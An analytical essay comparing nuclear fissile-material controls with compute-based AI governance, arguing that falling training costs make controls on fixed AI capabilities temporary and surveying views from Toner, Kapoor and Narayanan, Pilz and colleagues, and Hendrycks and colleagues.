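# The Lasting Cost of Nuclear Weapons and the Falling Cost of AI Capabilities

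## Fissile material and trained AI models as things to control

Nuclear nonproliferation aims to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries or to terrorists. Much of this work depends on controlling fissile material, which every nuclear weapon needs and which is difficult to make. AI governance researchers have borrowed the idea. Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of computing on specialised chips that few companies can make, so a government that wanted to control dangerous AI might start by controlling the chips.

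Whether controls modeled on those for fissile material would work for trained AI models depends a good deal on cost. Fissile material is usually said to have stayed scarce and expensive since 1945, while the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance shrinks every year.

### Fissile material and the work of making it

Physicists call a nucleus fissile if slow neutrons can split it. In arms control, "fissile material" usually means only highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, calls these the key ingredients in nuclear weapons (*About IPFM*).

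Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which weapons need, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024), a primer by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, puts that share at 3.5 to 5 percent for ordinary power reactors, 20 percent or more for highly enriched uranium, and typically 90 percent or more for weapons. The two isotopes have very similar chemical and physical properties, so separating them is hard and expensive. The group considers enrichment the main barrier to making a weapon from uranium.

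Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a nuclear reactor when neutrons strike uranium, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel. This is easier in principle than enriching uranium, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. But spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. A country that wants its own supply of plutonium or enriched uranium therefore has to build industrial facilities.

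The Union of Concerned Scientists says the main constraint on building nuclear weapons is a lack of weapon-usable material. The organization puts the global stock in 2024 at 1,250 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 metric tons of separated plutonium, but access to it is limited. A state or group with neither a stock nor a plant to produce the material cannot build a weapon until someone sells it the technology, as happened when enrichment technology passed from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran.

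Enrichment is measured in separative work units, or SWU. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) defines the SWU as the standard measure of the effort required to separate uranium isotopes. This is not "work" in the physics sense, as Energy Education's *Separative work unit* notes. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) defines the unit using only the amounts of uranium that go in and come out, as product and as waste, and the share of uranium-235 in each, so the definition does not depend on the type of machine used. Plants sell enrichment by the SWU, and American reactor operators paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025.

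### What training uses up, and three ways to count it

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to a figure cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

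The same training run can also be measured by how many chips it uses and for how long, or in dollars. Dollar figures depend on which costs are included. The main estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) covers only the final training run. It multiplies chip-hours by the depreciated price of the hardware, then adds 23 percent for networking, plus the cost of energy. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubles the estimate on average. When staff and experiments over a model's whole development are included, hardware makes up 47 to 64 percent of the total, research staff (including their equity) 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. Chips are by far the largest expense that an inspector could physically count.

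Training a model to a given standard becomes cheaper as algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a training method gets out of a given number of operations, and hardware price-performance is how many operations a dollar buys. In Pilz and colleagues' model, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), which yields performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Over time, better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ, so the same investment buys more performance and the same performance costs less.

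The two kinds of progress affect the three counts differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model able to pass a chemistry exam takes 1,200 blocks of computing to train, where a block is 10^21 operations. One chip completes a block in three months, and renting it for that time costs $5,000. Now suppose that a better algorithm halves the number of operations, and a new chip does three times the work for one and a half times the rent.

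| | Operations (blocks) | Chips for three months | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,200 | 1,200 | $6.0 million |
| Better algorithm only | 600 | 600 | $3.0 million |
| Better chip only | 1,200 | 400 | $3.0 million |
| Both | 600 | 200 | $1.5 million |

The better algorithm lowers all three counts. The better chip lowers the number of chips and the rent, and leaves the operations where they were. (If the new chip had cost three times as much to rent, it would have lowered only the number of chips.)

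This matters for writing rules, because every such rule has a control threshold, a size below which it does not apply. An agency that watches for groups of 1,000 chips would notice the run in the first row of the table and miss the other three. An agency that requires reports on runs above 10^24 operations (1,000 blocks) would notice the first and third rows, because new chips reduce the number of chips a run needs but not the number of operations. The better algorithm reduces both, so runs that use it would escape both agencies.

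Operations measure the work of training in roughly the way that separative work units (SWU) measure the work of enrichment, independently of the machine that does it. Producing a set amount of uranium at a set grade takes a number of SWU fixed by the unit's definition, though using more raw uranium can reduce it somewhat. A better plant can make each unit cheaper but can do little to reduce the number required. In AI, both the price of an operation and the number of operations needed to reach a given capability fall, and the two savings multiply. This comparison does not show how far the price of enrichment has fallen since 1945.

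### The frontier gets dearer while each capability gets cheaper

News reports describe AI costs as both rising and falling because training frontier models is getting more expensive while reaching a fixed capability is getting cheaper. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, so it moves as better models appear. According to figures collected by Pilz and colleagues, GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. A fixed capability is a level of performance that stays the same over time, such as passing a particular test.

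GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, is a convenient example because it is now small enough for one person to reproduce. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reprinted a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The original run used 32 chips for a week at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. Karpathy can now beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with eight newer chips in about three hours, for about $73. Most of the saving came from using fewer chip-hours, about 24 instead of 5,376, but the price of a chip-hour also fell, from $8 to about $3. Separating the effect of faster chips from that of better methods would require a count of operations, which these figures don't include. A model that matches GPT-2's score on 22 tests also may not match it in everything it can do.

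What a control has to achieve depends on whether it targets the moving frontier of AI or a fixed capability. Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls these "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". A government can find out who is building the most powerful systems in the world by watching the largest computing clusters, which stay large. But if it is worried about one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to keep watching that ability as it becomes affordable to more and more people.

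However, cheaper training does not by itself close the gap between rich and poor developers. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, which also helps the biggest spender. They imagine a "Capability X" that at first nobody can afford to train. A large company trains it first, then a mid-sized one, and eventually an individual, but by then the large company has something better. The large company can therefore keep its lead even as Capability X becomes widespread. The lead shrinks if performance nears a ceiling, as it did in handwritten digit recognition, where accuracy above 99 percent has left little room for improvement since the early 2000s.

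### Training a model and running it

All of these costs are for training and exclude inference, which is running the trained model. Training happens once, before anyone can use the model, and each use afterwards takes a small amount of computing. A developer that has paid for training can run as many copies as it has chips for.

Anyone who gets hold of a trained AI model's parameters can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and the result is called an open-weight model. Others keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse a request or cut off a customer. A thief who copied the parameters would escape that supervision.

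A country that gives away a kilogram of enriched uranium has a kilogram less, and somebody has to carry it across a border, where detectors may pick it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) grants that chips, like nuclear material, are countable, expensive and produced by a concentrated supply chain, all of which helps a regulator. But chips are not radioactive, and model weights are information, which people can copy without any comparable physical limit. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas a model needs training compute only for the first copy, and later copies need only the much smaller amount of compute it takes to run them.

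### The comparison in its simplest form

Fissile material has stayed scarce, while trained AI models get cheaper each year. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, and that AI has no equivalent.

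That last claim is too strong, because advanced chips are physical and hard to make. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts the need for finite physical inputs as the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies, and lists among their differences that only AI "is becoming much cheaper". Falling cost seems the better way to put the contrast. AI does need a physical input, but the relation between the amount of that input and the resulting capability is not stable.

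Comparisons between nuclear technology and AI are common. Politicians and company heads have called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and others have called for a Manhattan Project for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholarly work that makes the comparison. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history, strategy or institutions to discuss AI governance, and kept 43 works. They deal with four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Because Hatz selected only works that use the comparison, her review does not show what share of all writing on AI governance does so, though she judges the nuclear models dominant in proposals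 about catastrophic risk and international security.

Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, warns against plans that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to imagine. None of these uses requires the costs of the two technologies to change in the same way. Proposals to treat chips as the new uranium depend more on that similarity, because they rely on the same method of control, in which a few parties monitor or withhold a scarce input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes an appendix on the analogy between computing and uranium which, in Hatz's summary, already acknowledges that chips are harder to detect and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Hatz does not include falling cost among the differences that she says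 scholars consistently point to. Those differences do include the speed of AI progress, which is related, but a technology can advance quickly without its older achievements becoming cheap.

Those who do consider cost disagree about what it implies. One view is that controls on AI expire as each capability gets cheaper. Another is that governments can keep control over computing, at least where it matters most. A third is that the comparison is wrong about nuclear weapons, because bomb material became affordable long ago and something other than its price must explain why so few countries have the bomb. Choosing between these views requires knowing what fissile material has really cost, how fast the cost of training a fixed capability falls, how soon others can run a capability they did not train, and how long a computing chokepoint therefore lasts.

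## The view that controls on AI expire as a capability gets cheaper

People who hold this view think a government can keep a dangerous AI capability from most people only for a while. Toner, the director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former member of OpenAI's board, argued for it step by step in her 2025 essay.

### Why misuse is a fixed-capability problem

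She agrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that AI may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, that some people would certainly try, that society isn't ready, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she doesn't accept that only strict nonproliferation can manage the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep such models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks keeping them away indefinitely is the wrong goal.

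Her reason is that misuse requires only a fixed level of capability. A model that is good enough to help a terrorist with a pathogen stays good enough, and keeps getting cheaper, however much the most advanced models improve.

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips to train at first, and that the number needed falls by two-thirds every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. Training it would take about 3,700 chips after three years, about 400 after five, and about two after ten. At the start, officials could watch a few companies. By year five they would have to watch universities and ordinary businesses, and by year ten people's homes. The control becomes more invasive and less effective, because there are more places to look and each is easier to hide.

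Some of this spread has already happened. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) cites a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that used more training compute than GPT-3 had in 2020. The count leaves out anyone who matched GPT-3's performance with less compute, so it probably understates how many could match it.

Toner's thought experiment applies the same reasoning to uranium. In it, nuclear technology keeps improving, so each year a small bomb needs less uranium, and the uranium needs less enrichment. Inspectors could start by watching large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, she pictures international inspectors visiting a farmhouse.

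In this imagined world there is as much uranium as before, and control fails only because a weapon needs less and less of it. So pointing out that chips are physical and hard to make does not answer Toner. A better answer would be evidence that the computing needed stops falling, or that the really dangerous capabilities will always need something close to the world's largest cluster.

Toner's account does not separate the cost of training a model from the cost of running one. She writes that it is often only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class cluster can run on a gaming chip in a laptop. But the laptop only runs a model that has already been trained on a cluster, so its owner has to wait until somebody trains a small enough model and either publishes the weights or has them stolen. That delay therefore depends partly on what developers decide to release, which a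 government may be able to influence even if it can't affect the cost of training.

### The adaptation buffer

If restrictions can only delay the spread of a capability, their value depends on how people use the delay. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, society knows roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare.

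Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping their newest models private and letting months or years pass before anyone publishes an open equivalent. She accepts calling this nonproliferation, as long as nobody expects it to last. Researchers can also help preparation start earlier by forecasting capabilities before they arrive. For example, some AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025, Toner thought it was already clear that models would be able to help novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun.

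She gives examples of what governments could do with the time, much of it unrelated to AI, while warning that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology. To defend against cyberattacks, they could help the operators of power grids and water plants rework their security, and could pay for defensive tools built with the best models available. To defend against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and monitor outbreaks.

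A buffer of this kind opened in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software first. OpenAI set up a parallel programme. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, described both programmes as a head start for defenders, but also reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

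Informed opinions on how long the head start would last ranged from under three months to two years. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* predicted that actors hostile to the United States would have the same capabilities within a year or two, whatever regulators did. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought the head start was more or less over by June. He cited a public warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine powerful offensive capabilities to benign users.

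Toner's argument has limits that people who cite it can easily miss. It doesn't apply to controls aimed at the frontier of AI development. She says export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Her argument also doesn't cover AI takeover, the risk that AI systems escape human control. Societies have long adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have never had to deal with machines more capable than people. And if progress is fast enough to bring several new threats within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she isn't optimistic about our chances under any strategy.

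She also suspects that the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two, partly because they expect AI to change everything soon anyway. That is close to her own position. She mainly disagrees with people who think the delay can last longer than that.

### Cryptography as the precedent

On one version of this view, cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, may be a better precedent for AI than uranium. Governments once controlled cryptography and then lost control of it.

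In 1943 the US Navy paid about $50,000, or roughly $1 million in today's money, for each of the codebreaking machines it used against German ciphers. For decades afterwards only governments and large institutions could afford the computers that serious work required. In the late 1970s academic researchers published new methods, including the RSA encryption scheme, but few people owned a computer fast enough to use it until the early 1990s. The government's control of cryptography ended only when computing became cheap enough for ordinary people to use what researchers had published.

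Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute how the US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid most of these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Drawing on a wider history, Sherman (2026) similarly concludes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

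AI and encryption are both hard to design and easy to copy. Both get cheaper to use as hardware improves and have huge commercial value, and some of the people who work on each believe in giving it away. The history of encryption therefore supports the prediction that control of AI will fail, but it gives no reason to be relaxed about that. Losing control of encryption turned out well because encryption mostly protects people. If it had mainly helped thieves open other people's bank accounts, losing control of it would have been a disaster.

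The encryption precedent also fits training a model less well than copying one. Once RSA was published, people could implement it without a billion-dollar machine, whereas training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster. AI therefore looks more like uranium until someone publishes or steals the weights, and more like encryption afterwards. Khawam (2026) takes a similar middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

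### A forecast for an AI scientist

According to a 2025 forecast that builds on the cryptography comparison, by the early 2030s a leading laboratory could afford to train a model that matches human scientific reasoning. Such a model could give the expert advice that someone making a biological weapon would want. By the end of that decade, training one would cost single-digit millions of dollars.

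The starting point is a 2023 estimate by the AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that training a model equal to a human scientist would take about 10^35 operations. Their method estimates how much text a judge would need to read to tell the model's scientific papers from the scientist's. Similarly, the closer a coin is to fair, the more tosses it takes to show that it's biased, and halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of tosses. Published scaling laws relate a model's training compute to how well it predicts text, and so to how much the judge would need to read. The method treats the model as equal to the scientist if the judge couldn't tell them apart over the length of a whole paper.

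The forecast then assumes that better chips and algorithms together let a dollar buy about three times as much effective compute each year. It also assumes that progress eventually stops, after chips have improved about 250-fold and algorithms about 10,000-fold. The cost of a given amount of effective compute can therefore fall by a factor of at most about 2.5 million.

Those dates don't follow from these inputs. GPT-4 reportedly cost about $100 million for 10^25 operations. At that price, a run of 10^35 operations would have cost $10^18 in 2023. The table applies the forecast's rate and limits to the cost of that run and of a run of 10^30 operations.

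| Year | Fall in cost since 2023 | Cost of 10^35 operations | Cost of 10^30 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $1 billion billion | $10 trillion |
| 2032 | about 20,000-fold | $51 trillion | $510 million |
| 2035 | about 530,000-fold | $1.9 trillion | $19 million |
| 2039 | 2.5-million-fold (the limit) | $400 billion | $4 million |

If the run took 10^35 operations, no laboratory could pay for it in the early 2030s, and its price would never fall close to single-digit millions. The forecast does work with 10^30 operations, so its dates seem to assume a requirement about 100,000 times smaller than the headline number. The requirement could be that small, since the forecast treats 10^35 as an upper bound. Human scientists manage without reading billions of papers, and a better learning method might too. But the dates are inconsistent with a requirement of 10^35 operations, so it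 is a mistake to quote them together.

Other assumptions are also shaky. A paper that looks right may report an experiment that would never work, so writing papers that pass for a scientist's is weaker evidence of skill than the method requires. The tripling also has to reach outsiders, but leading laboratories now publish few of their methods. Theft would shorten the delay, because someone who steals the weights from the first laboratory to train the model doesn't have to wait for the price to fall.

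The forecast's most useful result still holds, because it doesn't depend on how much compute the model needs. If the cost falls threefold a year, a model that costs $500 million when a leading laboratory first trains it will cost $5 million a little over four years later. The same fall takes between six and seven years if the cost halves each year, and two years if it drops tenfold each year. Although it is very uncertain when an AI scientist will arrive, the time between its arrival and its spread depends mostly on how fast the cost falls, and researchers can measure that rate, at least for capabilities that exist now.

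### What enforcement would require

Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion by asking what governments would have to do. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. But once governments had built that system, they didn't have to rebuild it every few years.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on AI to erode constantly. They think rivals, especially states, can match a frontier capability within months, and that open-weight models follow closely behind, though measurements of that lag vary. A government that wouldn't accept this erosion would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps licensing model releases, then limiting open-weight models, then limiting access to capable models over the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strict control whether they would also restrict the movement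 of researchers between countries, and if not, where they would stop. They don't oppose every control. They call chip export controls a modest measure, and they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, attribute this erosion to suppliers losing the ability to exclude others. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that nobody else can get. In AI, chips come closest to meeting that condition, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in time. They conclude that export controls give the controlling country a temporary advantage, and that the policy question is how to use it.

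They also argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Between rival states, a three-year-old model may therefore be worth little, and a control that keeps a rival three years behind achieves something even though the rival eventually gets every capability it delays. But once a model gives a terrorist enough help, better models elsewhere don't reduce that help. Falling costs are therefore a much more serious problem for controls against misuse than for controls meant to preserve a lead, which fits Toner's decision to leave frontier targets out.

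The US government showed in 2026 how blunt restrictions on models can be. On June 12 Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had ordered it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company complied by switching off both models for every customer, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised an open letter against the order, said Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws but far from unbeatable. The episode supports the worry about invasive controls, but it doesn't test Toner's prediction about what happens later, when a great many people have the same capability. The order applied to two of the newest models in the world, both held by one company.

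### Whether adaptation can keep up

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main example is computer security. When the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies improved browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid people to report them. Nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough and that at one point 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

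They also worry that a single technical breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat a control on computing all at once. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on that control and prepared no other defences. With many defences in place, the others would still work if one failed.

Bernardi and colleagues give the most systematic account of those possible defences. They trace a harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most proposals for controlling advanced AI act on development and spread, while adaptation acts on the later stages. Against an attack on a power grid, for example, states could agree to track and prosecute attackers, operators could use AI to find and repair flaws, and hospitals could keep backup power. These measures still work when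 the attacker's model has become cheap, so they don't expire as a control on chips might.

But defences take time, and there may not be enough of it. War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* argues that defensive AI cannot close the gap that Mythos opened. Mythos reportedly turned known flaws into working attacks 72.4 percent of the time, while earlier Anthropic models rarely succeeded. Most of the organisations that would need to defend themselves were outside Project Glasswing.

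Toner had conceded much of this a year earlier. On The Cognitive Revolution she said that a disaffected teenager could use a new model long before thousands of American infrastructure operators had updated their old code. She expects a dangerous transition period, even if AI ends up helping defenders more than attackers. But she argues that a transition is different from a permanent state of danger, and that seeing it as a transition leads to better preparation.

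That reply is convincing for software, where a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. It is less convincing for biology, which is expected to be the next field to raise the problem, according to an article in Lawfare. Some of the defences on Toner's list, such as a universal flu vaccine, do not exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker with expert advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen DNA orders and track dangerous substances. This seems right, but these measures are also a form of nonproliferation, applied to laboratory supplies instead of chips. They will last longer than controls on computing only if those supplies stay harder to get than a trained model.

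Resilience is also politically difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay grants that the US government is bad at building it, because that requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a restriction on AI companies can take a single order from the executive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy because damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life. That is a good reason to start, but it doesn't make the work any quicker, and governments could easily waste the buffer.

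Bernardi and colleagues want both adaptation and controls on capabilities. They give three reasons not to rely on adaptation alone: it took decades to act against smoking after people understood the harm, AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and some damage could be permanent even if the failure is brief. They call controls on capabilities "a crucially important component of risk management" and warn developers not to treat adaptation as permission to release risky models. If a threat has no good defence yet, a control that expires in three years may still be worth having, provided that someone spends those years working on the defence.

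## The view that control over computing can be kept up

People who think control over computing can last mostly accept that each capability gets cheaper. Some think this matters less than it seems, because whoever spends the most on computing stays ahead and can use the lead to protect everyone else. Others would focus on keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, want governments to slow the fall in cost itself.

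### A lead that moves with the frontier

The case for relying on a lead comes from Pilz and colleagues, who describe an access effect and a performance effect that operate at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large developer spends $270 million on a training run every year and a small one spends $10 million. Capability X costs $270 million to train at the start, and each year better chips and algorithms cut the cost of any given capability to a third of what it was the year before.

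| | Cost of Capability X | What the small developer's $10 million buys, at starting prices | What the large developer's $270 million buys, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $270 million | $10 million | $270 million |
| After 1 year | $90 million | $30 million | $810 million |
| After 2 years | $30 million | $90 million | $2.4 billion |
| After 3 years | $10 million | $270 million | $7.3 billion |

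After three years, the price of Capability X has fallen far enough for the small developer to afford it (the access effect). By then, the large developer is training models that would have cost $7.3 billion at the start (the performance effect), and it still has 27 times as much computing as the small one.

Large developers' budgets have also grown. AI companies' spending on computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, according to a figure that Pilz and colleagues cite. If the large developer in the example doubled its budget every year, it would be spending 216 times as much as the small one after three years. It would reach later capabilities sooner, but the small developer would still get Capability X on the same date.

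Secrecy does delay the small developer. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost no such detail about GPT-4 in 2023. If the small developer misses enough of the leaders' advances that its costs fall by only half each year, it needs almost five years to reach Capability X instead of three.

The biggest spenders usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues want them to test for dangerous capabilities, tell governments what they find, and use the time before others catch up to build defences, as Anthropic set out to do with Project Glasswing. Even if everyone's models eventually become equally good, the company with the most chips can run more copies of a defensive model, and run them faster.

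The biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological models of this kind could help someone develop a weapon. An agency that monitored only the largest clusters would miss such models.

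A more serious difficulty is that a better model doesn't always give a better defence. If someone used a protein model to design a toxin, the owner of a somewhat better model might still fail to find a cure. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies which found that extra investment had widely varying effects on the balance between attack and defence, and that investment in missiles probably favours the attacker. If AI capabilities in biology also favour the attacker, a large lead could protect very few people.

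They accept this. Where attack has a strong advantage, they want governments to notice early and be ready to restrict the spread of the capability, if necessary through moratoria on particular kinds of research. They don't expect even a joint pause by the leaders to work on its own for long, because the access effect would keep bringing other developers to the point where the leaders had stopped. So they claim only that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the worst risks for a time.

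### Keeping chips, weights and services from rogue actors

So the argument from a lead needs some form of nonproliferation for biological weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their nonproliferation measures are for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think all nations share an interest in these measures. They expect the great powers to restrain each other instead by threatening to sabotage AI projects that look like a bid for dominance.

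Compute security, the measure closest to nuclear practice, means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from getting them to rogue actors. Governments would monitor shipments and keep inventories, and chips could transmit their location. Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would also build safeguards into their services to detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA synthesis firms can screen orders for known pathogens.

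A terrorist group could train a dangerous model, steal one, or ask a company's model for help. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a response to each threat, but they don't present these responses as mainly technical. A firmware update might make a chip report its location, but officials still have to enforce export controls, share reports of suspicious shipments with allies, and verify that owners have disposed of obsolete chips. Even if a company patches its computers, an employee could leak the model's weights out of conviction.

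Falling training costs don't weaken server security or model safeguards, but a group that can afford to train its own model doesn't need to steal one or get past another model's safeguards. In the long run the proposal therefore depends on compute security, which works best while a dangerous model still needs many good chips. Better algorithms make even old chips more dangerous, because a batch too weak to train a dangerous model today may be enough in a few years.

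Hendrycks and colleagues say that states which secured uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that chips now have similar strategic importance. The comparison is fair as a description of the starting position. A terrorist group with a few smuggled chips is much further from the frontier than a rival company or a large state, so controls aimed at such a group have more time to work. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the group from getting dangerous capabilities, and the gap between the group and those capabilities shrinks every year.

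### Whether small budgets catch up

Pilz and colleagues think a big spender can keep its lead unless performance nears a ceiling or returns diminish quickly. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that diminishing returns will shrink the lead until it hardly matters. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on each training run and never raises its budget. Its rival also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold.

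The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. For a model that makes the best use of *C* operations of training compute, they take a published scaling law:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^−0.155

No amount of computing removes the 1.7. Halving the rest takes about 90 times as much computing, and halving it again takes about 90 times more than that. The rival therefore needs more and more computing for smaller and smaller improvements, while the meek developer, which is further behind, can still make large improvements with relatively little.

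With these figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 a little over three years after the start. It falls to about 0.09 after ten years, when the rival is paying roughly $340 million for each run, and to about 0.01 after twenty. The timing depends on the scaling law, and an older law puts the peak at about ten years, but the gap eventually closes under both.

Data from real models don't yet confirm this. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best that a user could run for a fixed price, and found that scores on a test of general knowledge converged. But this comparison concerns the cost of running models. They had to use model size as a rough substitute for training cost, and by that measure the gap seemed to be constant or growing, so they call the data inconclusive.

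They also doubt that loss is a good measure. A model that has learned arithmetic may predict the average sentence hardly any better than one that hasn't, because few sentences contain sums. The scaling law describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, and it may not hold for models that learn from their own attempts at a task, as newer ones increasingly do.

If the argument is right, it weakens both positions above. The small developer gets Capability X no sooner, but by then the leader has less of an advantage to use for defence. Compute security also gets harder, since capabilities close to the frontier would eventually need only modest clusters. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which a few large companies are far ahead and regulators can concentrate on them. Once it closes, they suggest, governments may have to regulate data, algorithms and research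 breakthroughs as well as chips.

A year later Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a group that includes all three of them, narrowed the claim. Whether the gap closes depends on what one measures. Let *P*(*C*) be a model's performance with *C* operations of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations. Suppose the small developer's effective compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the large developer's by a larger factor *b*, both starting from *C*₀. A measure is "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates,

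*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0 as *t* grows.

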